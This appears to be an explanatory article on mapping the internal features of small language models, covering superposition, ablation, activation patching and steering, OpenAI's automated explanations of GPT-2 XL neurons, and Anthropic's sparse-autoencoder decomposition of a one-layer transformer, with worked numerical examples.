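# Mapping the internal features of small language models

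## What a feature map is and how it is tested

A feature map of a language model lists the properties of text that the model represents internally and records where in the model each one appears. An entry might be "this passage is in French" or "the text mentions a dog". Feature mapping is part of mechanistic interpretability, which tries to work out what a neural network computes from the numbers inside it rather than from its answers alone. Researchers with access to a model can inspect every one of those numbers. However, Anthropic's *Decomposing language models into understandable components* explains that researchers know the mathematics of a trained network exactly but do not know why it produces the behaviour they observe.

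Researchers have done much of the mapping on small language models. "Small" here covers everything from single-layer networks to models with about nine billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training.

### One prompt through a transformer

The models are transformers. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) set out a way of describing them that much later work uses. Given the prompt "The crowd cheered Barack", the model first splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. This example assumes one token per word, so there are four. The model looks up each token in a table to get a vector, a fixed-length list of numbers. This vector is the start of the token's residual stream, a running total that every later part of the model adds to. The stream has hundreds of entries, or dimensions, in small models and can have tens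 of thousands in large ones.

Each layer then performs two operations. The first is attention, which moves information between tokens. An attention head working at "Barack" can read from the residual stream at "crowd" and add what it picks up to the stream at "Barack". The second is the MLP layer, which processes each token's vector separately through a set of neurons, typically four times as many as the stream has dimensions. A neuron multiplies the entries of the vector by its own input weights, sums the results and passes the sum through a simple nonlinear function. In the plainest version, called ReLU, that function replaces negative numbers with zero. The outcome is a single number, the neuron's activation at that token:

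activation = ReLU(r · x + b)

Here x is the token's vector, r is the vector of the neuron's input weights, b is a constant, and the dot means multiplying the two vectors entry by entry and summing the results. The neuron then multiplies its output weights, a fixed vector o, by the activation and adds the result to the stream.

After the last layer, the model multiplies the final vector at "Barack" by one more matrix to get a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. A standard formula turns the logits into probabilities for the next token, and "Obama" should rank near the top. Every layer only adds to the stream, so the final vector is the sum of the original embedding and the contributions of all heads and neurons. The logit for "Obama" is therefore also a sum, if we ignore a rescaling step, as Elhage and colleagues do. One term in that sum runs directly from the embedding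 to the output, bypassing every layer. Elhage and colleagues observe that this term often seems to carry simple word-pair statistics, and they give "Barack" followed by "Obama" as an example.

An activation is any number, or vector of numbers, that the model computes while reading a text. A neuron is a physical unit of the network, so neurons can be counted without dispute. Calling something a feature means claiming that the model represents some property of the text, usually as a direction in its activations. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let’s Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques*, a lay guide, gives a toy case with three neurons. If their average activations over many texts about cats are (0.8, 0, 0.35), the line from zero to that point is the "cat" direction. A new text with activations (0.4, 0.9, 0.175) lies half as far along that line as the average cat text,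 and the second neuron's high activation doesn't affect the result.

Directions matter most in the residual stream, where no single coordinate is special. Elhage and colleagues point out that if you rotated the whole stream and adjusted the surrounding weights to match, the model would behave identically. Neurons are different because the nonlinear function acts on each one separately, so it was reasonable to hope that each neuron would represent one thing.

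### Three features in two dimensions

If a model represents more features than it has neurons, the features cannot each have a separate neuron. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) notes that this follows from the pigeonhole principle. But feature directions need not be at right angles to one another. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey by Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), works through an example with three features in two dimensions.

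A model could represent the features "French", "dog" and "law" as directions 120 degrees apart: (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). It would store a text by adding the directions of the features present. To read a feature back, it would take the dot product of the stored vector with that feature's direction and set negative results to zero.

| Properties present | Stored vector | Dot products (French, dog, law) | Reading |
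| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| French | (1, 0) | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| French and dog | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| All three | (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |
| None | (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

If a text has only one of the three properties, the reading is exact. If it has two, the correct features appear at half strength. If it has all three, its vector is the same as that of a text with none, so no method of reading the vector could tell the two texts apart. How serious these errors are depends on how often the properties occur together. If each is present in one text in a hundred, independently of the others, only about 1% of texts with any of the three have more than one.

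Shi and colleagues also calculate when sharing a dimension reduces error, for the still simpler case of two on-or-off features and one dimension. Suppose each feature is active with probability p. A model that keeps one feature and drops the other has an expected squared error of p. A model that stores them as +1 and −1 makes errors only when both are active, so its expected squared error is 2p². Sharing therefore gives a smaller error whenever p is below one half, and a much smaller one when the features are rare.

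If the two coordinates in the table are neurons, the first responds to three unrelated things, since it is nonzero for French, dogs and law. Such a neuron is called polysemantic, while one that responds to a single thing is called monosemantic. Superposition is the hypothesis that real models store more features than they have dimensions by giving features overlapping directions, as in the example, and that this is why researchers find polysemantic neurons.

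*Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), a later study led by Elhage, showed that training can produce this arrangement. When small ReLU networks had to store more features than they had dimensions, they arranged the features in triangles, pentagons and other regular shapes. The paper calls it "very unclear what to generalize" to real networks.

The caution was warranted, because polysemantic neurons are weak evidence for superposition. If two features start on separate neurons and their directions are both rotated by 45 degrees, each neuron responds to both features, yet the directions are still at right angles and do not overlap. Shi and colleagues use this case to distinguish polysemanticity from superposition, and *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* adds other cases, including features that the network does not represent as directions. Such alternatives could explain some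 polysemantic neurons and superposition the rest, but according to Shi and colleagues, nobody has measured the proportions in a trained model. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), another review, also classes superposition in large language models as a hypothesis.

Newer evidence shows that the compression is feasible outside toy data. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) took an MLP layer of 8,192 sparsely active neurons that had learned from ordinary text and trained a dense layer of 1,024 neurons to imitate it. The dense layer came close, with a normalised error of 0.078. This does not establish that ordinary dense layers got their mixed neurons this way, and Cammarata argues in the essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026) that the field misread its founding examples and that most neurons have one main job. A map can list neurons if that is true, but otherwise researchers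 need something like a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns a larger set of directions from the activations.

### What makes a feature active, and what it does

Whatever units a map uses, each entry must describe what in the text makes the feature active and how the feature affects the output. In the formula for a neuron, the input weights r determine what activates it, and the output weights o, together with everything downstream, determine its effect. Training can set r and o independently, so the two descriptions need not match.

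To find out what a feature represents, researchers usually collect the texts on which it is most active, describe what they share, and check whether the description predicts activity on new text. This takes little effort, but researchers can easily fool themselves with it. Shi and colleagues cite a 2021 experiment by Bolukbasi and colleagues in which the texts that most strongly activated randomly chosen directions showed a coherent pattern about as often as the texts for trained neurons did. Ten passages that all seem to concern the sea are therefore weak evidence by themselves that a feature represents the sea.

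Even if a description predicts a feature's activity perfectly, this shows only that the information is present, not that the model uses it. If a model represents "is in French" along one direction of the residual stream but no later layer reads from that direction, a researcher could use the activations to tell whether each text was in French, but the information would have no effect on the model's output. Or the direction might track accented letters, which correlate with French in the test texts, while another part of the model handles the language itself. To show that the model uses the information, researchers have to change the activation and see whether the output changes.

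Ablation, one of three common tests, removes a component's contribution. For a neuron, this means setting its activation to zero or to its average over many texts. Using the average disturbs the rest of the model less. For a direction w of length one, it means replacing the vector x with x − (x · w)w, which leaves nothing along w. If the model then gives "Obama" a much lower logit after "Barack", the component was contributing to that prediction.

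Activation patching uses two prompts. Researchers run the model on "The crowd cheered Barack" and save the vector at the last token in some middle layer. They then run it on "The crowd cheered Angela", replace the corresponding vector with the saved one, and let the remaining layers finish. They measure the logit of "Obama" minus the logit of "Merkel". If patching changes this difference from negative to positive, the copied vector carried the information that decides between the two names. Researchers can then copy smaller parts of the vector, down to a single neuron or direction, until the effect disappears. One advantage of patching over setting activations to zero is that the model does produce the inserted values on real text, though perhaps not in that combination.

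Steering instead adds to x. During generation, the researcher replaces x with x + αw at each token, where α sets the strength, and reads what the model writes. The company Goodfire did this with an eight-billion-parameter model. Its own assessment, in *Understanding and steering Llama 3*, is that the control over behaviour is precise and quantitative.

If features overlap, none of these tests fully isolates one feature. In the example above, a text that only mentions a dog has the vector (−0.5, 0.87). Ablating the French direction leaves (0, 0.87), which lowers the reading for "dog" from 1 to 0.75. A change in the output after an ablation may therefore be partly due to overlapping features. Steering also shows only that a direction can affect the text, not how much it normally does, because a large enough α may produce an effect even if the direction's natural activations are too small to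 matter.

Shi and colleagues sort claims about features by the evidence they require, which gives a useful scale for judging any map. The least demanding claim is that some decoder can recover the property from the activations at all. More demanding claims are that the decoder recovers it accurately, that the method has found the model's own direction for it, or that the model behaves the same when its activations are replaced with a reconstruction from the listed features. The next is that intervening on the feature changes behaviour through the pathway the researcher proposed. The most demanding claim is that the description predicts the results of interventions that were not used to build it. A claim does not necessarily imply the ones below it, and a map can do well at one level without having been tested at the next.

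### Why researchers chose small models

The most obvious reason to map small models is that they take less work. Goodfire mapped GPT-2 Small, a 2019 OpenAI model with 12 layers and roughly 124 million parameters, by training a sparse network to stand in for its MLP layers. Goodfire's *Replicating circuit tracing for a simple mechanism* reports 49,152 features per layer, or 589,824 in all. Each feature needs a description and, ideally, a test of its effect. At the lower end of the size range, a few people can go through a single layer of 512 neurons one by one. A complete list also makes it harder to show only the examples that worked.

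Access is another reason. Ablation, patching and steering all require changing the model's internal activations while it runs, which outsiders can do only if the developer has published the weights. Developers have published the weights of many models in this size range, so different groups can build on the same ones. The website Neuronpedia hosts feature maps for models from the Gemma, Qwen, Olmo and Llama families.

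A feature's effect on the output is also harder to trace in deeper models. In a one-layer model, a neuron's output goes straight to the final matrix, so one can calculate from the weights which tokens it makes more or less likely, again apart from the rescaling step. In a deeper model, that output also feeds into the later layers and changes what they compute. Information can pass through or bypass each attention or MLP stage, so every stage doubles the number of possible routes from embedding to logits. A one-layer model has two stages and four routes. GPT-2 Small has 24 stages and about 17 million routes, and for GPT-3, with its 96 layers, the number has 58 digits. Elhage and colleagues began with models of at most two layers and left out the MLP layers because they had found those much harder to understand. They expected their results to be at least partly relevant to larger models, but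 described a full account of such models as still very far off.

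## GPT-2 XL: a written explanation for each of 307,200 neurons

In *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (May 2023), Bills, Cammarata and colleagues at OpenAI used GPT-4 to write a short explanation of each of the 307,200 MLP neurons in GPT-2 XL. This older OpenAI model has 1.5 billion parameters and 48 layers of 6,400 neurons each. Until then, people had mostly inspected neurons by hand, a few at a time. The team also gave each explanation a numerical score, and most of the scores were low. They released the explanations and scores publicly, so other groups could check what a high or low score meant.

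### Explain, simulate, score

The method first runs GPT-2 XL on a large sample of text and records every neuron's activation at every token. According to *The Importance of Prompt Tuning for Automated Neuron Explanations* (Lee, Oikarinen and colleagues, 2023), the sample is 60,000 random excerpts of 64 tokens, and GPT-4 receives the five on which a neuron was most active. *Automated Interpretability*, a class summary by Atkinson and Feucht (2024), gives 50,000 excerpts and the top 20 instead. GPT-4 receives the excerpts as a list of tokens with the neuron's activation beside each one, and returns a phrase as the explanation. One example, from The Decoder's *OpenAI tests whether GPT-4 can explain the workings of AI*, is a neuron that fires on references to "movies, characters, and entertainment".

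In the second step, GPT-4 acts as a simulator. It receives the phrase and some new text, but no activations, and predicts how active the neuron will be at each token. The third step compares these predictions with the real activations. The score is their correlation coefficient:

score = Σ(aᵢ − ā)(sᵢ − s̄) / √(Σ(aᵢ − ā)² × Σ(sᵢ − s̄)²)

Here aᵢ is the real activation at token i, sᵢ is the simulated one, and ā and s̄ are their averages. A score of 1 means that the simulated values rise and fall exactly in proportion to the real ones, and 0 means that there is no linear relation. Suppose a neuron reads the sentence "We met on Wednesday evening", and two candidate explanations lead to these predictions:

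| Token | Real activation | Simulated from "days of the week" | Simulated from "times of day" |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| We | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| met | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| on | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Wednesday | 8 | 10 | 0 |
| evening | 2 | 0 | 10 |

All three columns average 2. For "days of the week" the numerator is 4 + 4 + 4 + 48 + 0 = 60 and the denominator is √(48 × 80), or about 62, so the score is 0.97. For "times of day" the terms in the numerator cancel and the score is exactly 0, even though the neuron is active at "evening". An explanation can therefore get a high correlation score by predicting the strongest activations, even if it misses the weak ones.

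The score depends on the choice of text too. Most neurons are inactive most of the time, so a few random excerpts may contain no activation to predict. Bills and colleagues therefore also computed "top-and-random" scores, using a mix of random excerpts and excerpts that activate the neuron strongly.

A good correlation doesn't guarantee that the predictions are good enough for the rest of the network. As a check, the team replaced a neuron's activations with the simulated ones while GPT-2 XL was running and measured how far its next-token probabilities moved. They compared this with the shift from replacing the activations with the neuron's average, which is a form of ablation:

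ablation score = 1 − (average shift with simulated activations / average shift with the mean activation)

If the average value shifts the output by a distance of 0.02 and the simulated values shift it by 0.005, the ablation score is 0.75. An explanation no better than the average scores 0, and a worse one scores below 0. Computing this score takes a lot of compute, and Atkinson and Feucht report that the team mostly relied on correlation after finding it a reasonable proxy. The team also confirmed that people preferred the explanations with higher scores. Without that check, high scores could have come from phrases that helped another copy of GPT-4 but meant little to a human reader.

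The ablation check tests only whether an explanation predicts when a neuron fires, with errors weighted by how much they matter. It doesn't measure what the neuron contributes when it fires. OpenAI's *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, which announced the project, gives the example of a neuron that activates on full stops. The neuron could be signalling that the next word needs a capital letter, or it could be adding one to a count of sentences. "Full stops" would be the right explanation in either case and would earn a high ablation score.

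### What the scores were

OpenAI acknowledged that the vast majority of the explanations scored poorly. Lee and colleagues repeated the procedure on ten randomly chosen neurons from each layer and got an average score of 0.12, though they used a weaker simulator than GPT-4, which may have lowered the score somewhat. OpenAI counted over 1,000 neurons with a score of at least 0.8, which it took to mean that the explanation covered most of the neuron's strongest activity. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (Huang, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) puts the number at about 1,700. Even the higher count is only 0.6% of the neurons, and OpenAI thought most of the well-explained ones were not very interesting.

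Explanation scores fell in deeper layers. The thousand best-explained neurons were mostly in the early layers, where the residual stream is still close to the token embeddings and a neuron can respond to particular words without much context. To see how well individual tokens alone predicted activations, the team replaced the explanations with a lookup table of each neuron's average activation on each token. Comparing the explanations with this baseline helped them find less trivial neurons, including some that respond to similes. They also found a "pattern break" neuron and a "don't stop" neuron.

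The scores dropped sharply when the team applied the method to larger models. OpenAI suggested this might be because later layers are harder to explain. The drop was a setback for a project whose eventual aim was to find safety problems in the company's largest models. Human contractors also wrote explanations, which scored better than GPT-4's.

One success is neuron 131 in layer 5, which GPT-4 explained as responding to citations. In the example shown in *Explainability for Large Language Models* (2023), a survey, the real activations agreed with that on a reference to chapter and verse. But high scores did not always survive closer inspection. Huang and colleagues sampled 300 of the neurons that had scored 0.8 or more and tested each explanation on sentences written to fit it, as well as on sentences from a large corpus that made the neuron fire. Some of what they found:

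| GPT-4's explanation | Neuron fires, as predicted | Neuron should fire but doesn't | Neuron fires unexpectedly in |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Days of the week | Wednesday | Thursday | a sentence about Philadelphia |
| Four-digit years | 1959 | 2003 | a sentence about revamping a website |
| Reflexive pronouns | themselves | herself | a sentence about a doorknob |
| Names of mathematicians, scientists and artists | Einstein | Stephen Hawking | a sentence about a software engineer |

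On average, a neuron fired on 64% of the test sentences that fitted its explanation (the precision), and the explanation covered 50% of the sentences on which the neuron fired (the recall). Within this group, higher-scoring explanations did not do better on the combined measure (the correlation was −0.1), but all the scores were 0.8 or above, which left little variation to correlate with.

Huang and colleagues show how an explanation that is wrong half the time can still get a perfect score. Suppose a neuron fires only on "2000" and its explanation is "the years 2000 and 2001". The score is calculated from five top excerpts and five random ones. The top excerpts all contain "2000", so they cannot reveal the mistake. If one excerpt in a thousand contains "2001", the chance that any of the five random ones does is about 0.5%.

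They then used a form of activation patching to test whether the neurons carry the concepts GPT-4 assigned to them. For example, they gave GPT-2 XL the prompt "The year after 2023 is", but replaced the activation of a neuron explained as "years" with its activation on "The year after 2000 is". If that neuron carries the year, the model should now answer 2001. The researchers never found a task in which swapping one neuron changed the answer this way. They also swapped groups of neurons whose explanations best matched the concept. Except on numbers, this worked about as well as swapping neurons chosen at random.

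The result for single neurons is weaker evidence against the explanations than it may seem, because a neuron could contribute a little to representing years without being able to change the answer alone. The comparison with random groups is stronger evidence, because other ways of choosing neurons did much better. When Huang and colleagues ranked first-layer neurons by how closely their activations tracked the concept in the test prompts, the top 20% accounted for 80% of the causal effect. Some neurons therefore mattered for these tasks, but GPT-4's explanations were not a good guide to which ones.

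### Why an explanation scores badly

A low score may mean that the neuron has no simple description, as one would expect of a polysemantic neuron. The team tested this idea by looking for better units in the same activations. They started from a random direction in layer 10, had GPT-4 explain and simulate it, adjusted the direction to correlate better with the simulation, and repeated the cycle. The resulting directions had an average top-and-random score of 0.718, compared with 0.147 for that layer's neurons. Since GPT-4 did the explaining and simulating in both cases, the choice of unit must account for much of the difference. However, the procedure selects directions for being easy to describe, and the model may not use them. The result also does not prove that the neurons are hopelessly mixed, a view that Cammarata, who had the initial idea for the 2023 project, now rejects. Researchers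 re-examined the question in GPT-2 XL's neurons in 2026.

The explainer may also have missed a pattern that was there. The contractors' better scores suggest this, and so does the improvement OpenAI got when it asked GPT-4 to think of possible counterexamples and revise its explanation after seeing how the neuron responded to them. Larger explainers did better, though the gains came slowly. Weaker explainers had trouble with the formatting. When Lee and colleagues replaced the long list of tokens and numbers with plain text and a list of the most active words, the average score on random neurons rose from 0.096 to 0.125 with GPT-3.5 as the explainer. With GPT-4 it went from 0.121 to 0.124, a difference too small to be meaningful. OpenAI's "neuron puzzles", artificial activation patterns with a known answer, are a cleaner test of an explainer because they remove the possibility that the neuron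 was polysemantic.

With real neurons, it is often unclear which of these problems is present. Neuronpedia has two explanations of the first neuron in GPT-2 Small. GPT-4 Turbo's is "words that indicate personal names or locations", while GPT-5's mentions a specific NBA player and sequences of repeated numerals. Either GPT-4 Turbo missed the pattern, or the neuron responds to several things and each model described only some of them. Neuronpedia also lists another neuron in the same layer for which GPT-4 Turbo reported finding no pattern.

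Even a correct explanation gets a low score if the simulator cannot apply it. To predict when a "pattern break" neuron activates, for example, GPT-4 would have to identify the pattern in the new text and then where it breaks. Bills and colleagues found that larger simulators did better but had not reached human performance. The average score of 0.12 therefore understates how good the explanations were, by an unknown amount.

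The remaining sources of error can push a score in either direction. If the texts used for scoring contain few strong activations, one bad prediction can give a reasonable explanation a low score, as with "evening" in the example above, while a broad explanation can score well if the texts contain none of its counterexamples. The explainer's sample can also mislead it. GPT-4 saw only a few excerpts with the highest activations, so if all of them were about football, it could not tell whether the neuron responded to football or to sport in general. EleutherAI, a research group that works on open models, describes a feature that is active on "stop" after "don't" or "won't". "The word 'stop'" is too broad an explanation, and "'stop' after 'don't'" is too narrow. EleutherAI considers simulation scoring biased towards explanations that are too broad.

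Because of a bug, OpenAI computed the activations with a slightly different nonlinear function from the one GPT-2 was built with. It disclosed this in August 2023 in a notice in the project's code repository (reproduced by the software index Ecosyste.ms). In GPT-2 Small, for which OpenAI had released a separate set of explanations, the median error was 0.009 and one activation in a thousand was off by more than 0.17. OpenAI described the model's behaviour as very similar with either function.

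### Reuse on SAE features, and descriptions of what a unit promotes

The method needs only a number at each token, so it works on SAE features as well as neurons. Neuronpedia's *oai_token-act-pair* explanations use OpenAI's original prompt for features of Gemma 2B, including one labelled "the beginning of a new text or document". The number of features soon made the method expensive. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024) estimates that covering every feature in one public set of SAEs for two Gemma 2 models would take tens of millions of explanations. The paper introduces five cheaper scoring methods, including one based on the effects of intervening on a feature.

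That last idea addresses the gap in the full-stop example, since the 2023 explanations described only the text that activates a neuron. In *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025) instead describe a unit by what it promotes. One of their methods, VocabProj, multiplies the unit's output direction by the model's final matrix, after the usual rescaling, to get a logit for every token. An explainer model then writes a description from the 50 tokens with the highest logits and the 50 with the lowest. VocabProj needs only one matrix multiplication and no input text, but it misses the unit's effects through later layers. TokenChange captures those effects by running the model on 32 short random prompts, with and without the unit held at a high activation, and listing the tokens whose logits change most.

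One feature, for example, activates on sentences about competition in business and finance, and promotes words to do with war. Together, these two descriptions suggest that the feature helps produce phrases like "trade war" and "bidding war", which a reader couldn't infer from either description alone. This is why it matters to describe both what activates a feature and what the feature promotes.

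Gur-Arieh and colleagues compared the methods on neurons and SAE features from GPT-2 Small, Gemma 2 2B and two versions of Llama 3.1 8B, testing inputs and outputs separately. For the input test, a language model wrote five sentences that should activate the neuron or feature and five that should not. The description passed if the first five had the higher average activation. For the output test, the researchers amplified the neuron or feature while the model containing it generated text, then did the same with two others chosen at random. A judge model then picked which of the three sets of text fitted the description, a choice it would get right a third of the time by guessing.

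Descriptions based on activating text did better on the input test. For neurons in the instruction-tuned Llama model, they passed 86% of the time, against 71% for VocabProj and 74% for TokenChange. They did worse on the output test. For features of Gemma 2's residual stream, the judge picked the right text 49% of the time using them, 57% using VocabProj and 55% using TokenChange. Combining all three kinds of evidence generally gave the best results on both tests. Neuronpedia's *np_token-act-pair-logits*, a version of OpenAI's prompt modified in May 2025, likewise shows the explainer the tokens a unit promotes most.

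Both tests are fairly lenient. A description can pass the input test while predicting individual activations badly, and the output test, like other steering experiments, does not measure what the unit does at its normal strength. Some SAE features are considered "dead" because researchers have never found a text that activates them. Gur-Arieh and colleagues used output-based descriptions, which describe what a feature promotes, to find inputs that activated some of these features in Gemma 2.

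## A one-layer transformer split into thousands of features

Five months after OpenAI released its neuron explanations, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic tried explaining features instead of neurons in *Towards Monosemanticity* (2023). They trained a sparse autoencoder on the 512 MLP neurons of a one-layer transformer and obtained several thousand features. The typical feature was far easier to describe than the typical neuron.

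One of the neurons was active on academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. Bricken and colleagues had first tried to train models without such polysemantic neurons, but these appeared even when only one neuron could be active at a time. They therefore left the model as it was and looked for better units in its activations.

The transformer has one attention layer and one ReLU MLP layer, with a residual stream of 128 dimensions. The group trained it on 100 billion tokens from the Pile, a public collection of text. They chose a single layer partly because such a small model probably has fewer features to find, and partly because a feature's effect on the logits is nearly linear in a one-layer model. Bricken and colleagues point out that the results may not carry over to deeper models, because linear directions are especially likely to work in a model that uses its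 activations almost linearly. A parallel project gave them some confidence, because it had found interpretable features in transformers with several layers. *Comparing Anthropic’s Dictionary Learning to Ours*, by a member of that project's team, explains that the team trained its autoencoders on the residual stream, so the two projects' methods were not identical.

### The encoder, the decoder and the loss

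Let x be the list of 512 neuron activations at one token. An SAE with m features first computes m feature activations, f, and then uses them to rebuild x:

f = ReLU(W_e(x − b_d) + b_e)

x̂ = W_d f + b_d

The vector b_d is a learned baseline, which the SAE subtracts at the start and adds back at the end. The encoder, W_e, has one row of weights for each feature, and b_e holds one constant for each feature, which works as a threshold. Each entry of f is therefore calculated like an ordinary neuron's activation. Each column of the decoder, W_d, is one feature's direction. The rebuilt vector x̂ is the baseline plus the sum of the active features' directions, each multiplied by that feature's activation.

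Training adjusts all these numbers to minimise the average, over many tokens, of

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖f‖₁

The first term is the squared error of the reconstruction. The second is the L1 penalty, which is a constant λ times the sum of the feature activations. A higher λ gives fewer active features and a worse reconstruction. Each column of W_d must have length one. Otherwise training could halve every activation and double every direction, which would halve the penalty without changing x̂.

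For a small example, take two neurons and the three directions used earlier, (1, 0) for "French", (−0.5, 0.87) for "dog" and (−0.5, −0.87) for "law". Suppose b_d is (1, 1), b_e is zero, and the encoder's rows are the same three directions. At a token with x = (2, 1), subtracting the baseline b_d leaves (1, 0). Multiplying by the encoder's rows gives 1, −0.5 and −0.5, and ReLU sets the negative values to zero, so f = (1, 0, 0). The decoder returns (1, 0) + (1, 1) = (2, 1), which is exactly x. The table compares this f with other possible values when λ is 0.1.

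| Feature activations f | Reconstruction x̂ | Squared error | L1 penalty | Loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| (1, 0, 0) | (2, 1) | 0 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| (2, 1, 1) | (2, 1) | 0 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| (0.95, 0, 0) | (1.95, 1) | 0.0025 | 0.095 | 0.0975 |
| (0, 0, 0) | (1, 1) | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The first two rows rebuild x perfectly, so their losses differ only because of the penalty. The third has the lowest loss even though its activation is too small, so the L1 term pulls activations below their correct values. Because of problems with this penalty, Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues proposed a modified design in *Improving Sparse Decomposition of Language Model Activations with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*.

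In a trained SAE, the encoder's rows usually differ from the decoder's columns. If two features have similar directions, reading each one along its own direction also picks up the other. Bricken and colleagues found that the encoder rows of such features pointed further apart than their decoder columns, which reduces this interference.

Stronger algorithms for finding sparse codes exist, but the group worried that they might recover features that the transformer itself could not access. An SAE has almost the same form as an MLP layer, so the two should have a similar ability to extract features.

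A sparse reconstruction may not use the model's own directions. Conjecture's *[Interim research report] Taking features out of superposition with sparse autoencoders* had tested this earlier on artificial data built from twice as many known directions as there were dimensions. An SAE recovered almost all of the directions when λ was within a range spanning nearly a factor of ten. When λ was too low, the reconstruction could be good even though the directions were wrong. The researchers also tried a small language model's activations, whose true directions were unknown. Those results looked different enough from the ones on artificial data that they wanted further experiments.

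### Training on eight billion activations

Bricken and colleagues ran the transformer on 40 million passages and kept the activations at 250 tokens from each, which gave 10 billion vectors. They trained each SAE on just over 8 billion of these vectors without repeating any. The features seemed sharper to them when they used more data. The SAEs ranged from 512 features, one per neuron, to 131,072, or 256 per neuron. They mostly analyzed one with 4,096 features.

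Even that dictionary has about 4.2 million weights, compared with 131,000 in the MLP layer it describes. The group estimated that an SAE with 100 features per neuron would need about 20 billion parameters for a layer of 10,000 neurons. Despite the size of such dictionaries, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues later applied the method to Claude 3 Sonnet, one of Anthropic's commercial models, in *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2024).

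During training, some SAE features stop activating on any input, and training can't correct them because a ReLU that always outputs zero passes back no gradient. The group revived these dead features at steps 25,000, 50,000, 75,000 and 100,000 out of a million. Each time, they found the features that had not been active for 12,500 steps and measured the SAE's loss on 819,200 inputs. For each dead feature they drew one input with probability proportional to the square of its loss, which favored inputs the SAE reconstructed poorly, and made that input the feature's new direction. They gave the feature's encoder row the same direction but only a fifth of the average length, so that the feature would activate weakly at first and disturb little else.

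The procedure caused sudden jumps in the loss, and some features still ended up inactive. In the 4,096-feature dictionary, 168 were inactive on all of 100 million tokens, and another 292 were active on fewer than one token in a million. Almost none of the very rare features were interpretable, so the group treated them as a by-product of training and left both kinds out of the analysis. Neel Nanda repeated the experiment on a different one-layer model and reported his results in a comment published with the study. More than half of his features were very rare, and nearly all of those had the same encoder direction. The direction reappeared when he trained another dictionary from a different random start, which suggests that it reflects something in the transformer, though he couldn't work out what. A significant fraction of his other features were interpretable.

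The group also had no single metric for how good an SAE was. They tried one based on the total information needed to describe the activations, but it didn't track how interpretable the features were. Reconstruction error was not enough either, because it counts errors in all 512 dimensions of the MLP activations. The MLP layer passes these activations into a stream of only 128 dimensions, so at least three-quarters of the dimensions of activation space cannot affect the output. In the end, the researchers combined reconstruction error with counts of how often features were active, tests on artificial data, and their own reading of the features.

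### Five tests of an Arabic-script feature

The group examined a few features in detail, starting with number 3450, which appeared to represent Arabic script. To decide independently whether a token belonged to Arabic text, they used the Unicode standard, which gives Arabic characters their own ranges of codes. They calculated how much more probable each string would be in Arabic script than in the data as a whole.

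The first test was specificity, or how often the text is Arabic when the feature is active. Arabic script makes up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which the feature is active. That share rises from 25% for the weakest activations to 98% for those above 5. The weak activations affect the output less, but they may also mean that the SAE's direction is slightly off.

Sensitivity is how often feature 3450 is active when the text is Arabic. Across 40 million tokens, the correlation between the feature's activation and the Unicode-based score was 0.74. Some of the misses are systematic. In a random sample, the feature was inactive on all five instances of the prefix "al-", the Arabic equivalent of "the", while another Arabic feature was active on all five. Many Arabic characters are also split into two tokens, and feature 3450 usually activates only on the second.

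The third test looks at how the feature affects the model's output. The SAE is trained only on activations, not logits, so a sensible effect on the logits is independent evidence. The researchers used the model's weights to calculate how much the feature raises or lowers each token's logit. Most of these logit weights were near zero, but a small, separate group of tokens had high weights, and these were Arabic characters and the tokens that begin them.

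This calculation can exaggerate a feature's importance, for instance if the feature is active only where other features already make those tokens very unlikely. The group therefore also ablated the feature on real passages by subtracting its contribution from the neuron activations, leaving the SAE's reconstruction error in place, and running the rest of the model. The Arabic tokens became less probable, and the only tokens that became more probable were punctuation marks that other scripts also use. Finally, they gave the model the numbers from 1 to 10 and held the feature at its highest observed activation, and the model continued the text in Arabic script instead of with more numbers.

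The fourth test was whether any single neuron did the same job as the feature. When the 20 texts that most strongly activated each neuron were checked, only one text across all the neurons contained Arabic, and that neuron's other texts were nearly all English. The feature's direction has sizeable coefficients on 27 neurons, and the three largest are negative. The neuron whose activity matched the feature most closely responds to a mixture of non-English languages. Features usually seem to be spread out in this way. In Nanda's replication, 92% of the features were spread over many neurons, and only 4% were mostly a single neuron.

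The last test used a second transformer, trained on the same data from a different random start. An SAE trained on its activations had a feature that was also specific to Arabic script, and its activations had a correlation of 0.91 with those of feature 3450.

Three other features went through similar tests. One responds to DNA sequences written as strings of A, T, C and G, another to Hebrew, and a third to base64, a way of writing computer data as letters, digits and a few symbols.

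| Feature | Correlation with the text-based score | Correlation with its counterpart in the second model | Most similar neuron |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Arabic script | 0.74 | 0.91 | Mixed non-English languages |
| DNA | 0.80 | 0.92 | Rarely active on DNA |
| Base64 | 0.38 | 0.85 | Also active on code and web addresses |
| Hebrew | 0.55 | 0.92 | The same neuron as for Arabic |

The group thinks the base64 figure is low mostly because the score also counts hexadecimal strings, which have their own feature. For DNA, most disagreements were real DNA sequences that the score missed because they contained a space or punctuation.

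### Ratings of the whole dictionary

Bricken and colleagues picked these four features because a simple program can check them. No such program exists for a feature like "text about fantasy games", so they used ratings to assess the rest. One of the researchers scored a small sample, 162 features and neurons in total, without knowing which were which. He saw examples from the whole range of activations, not only the strongest. The median score out of 14 was 12 for features and 0 for neurons, where 0 means that he couldn't form a guess about what a feature or neuron represented.

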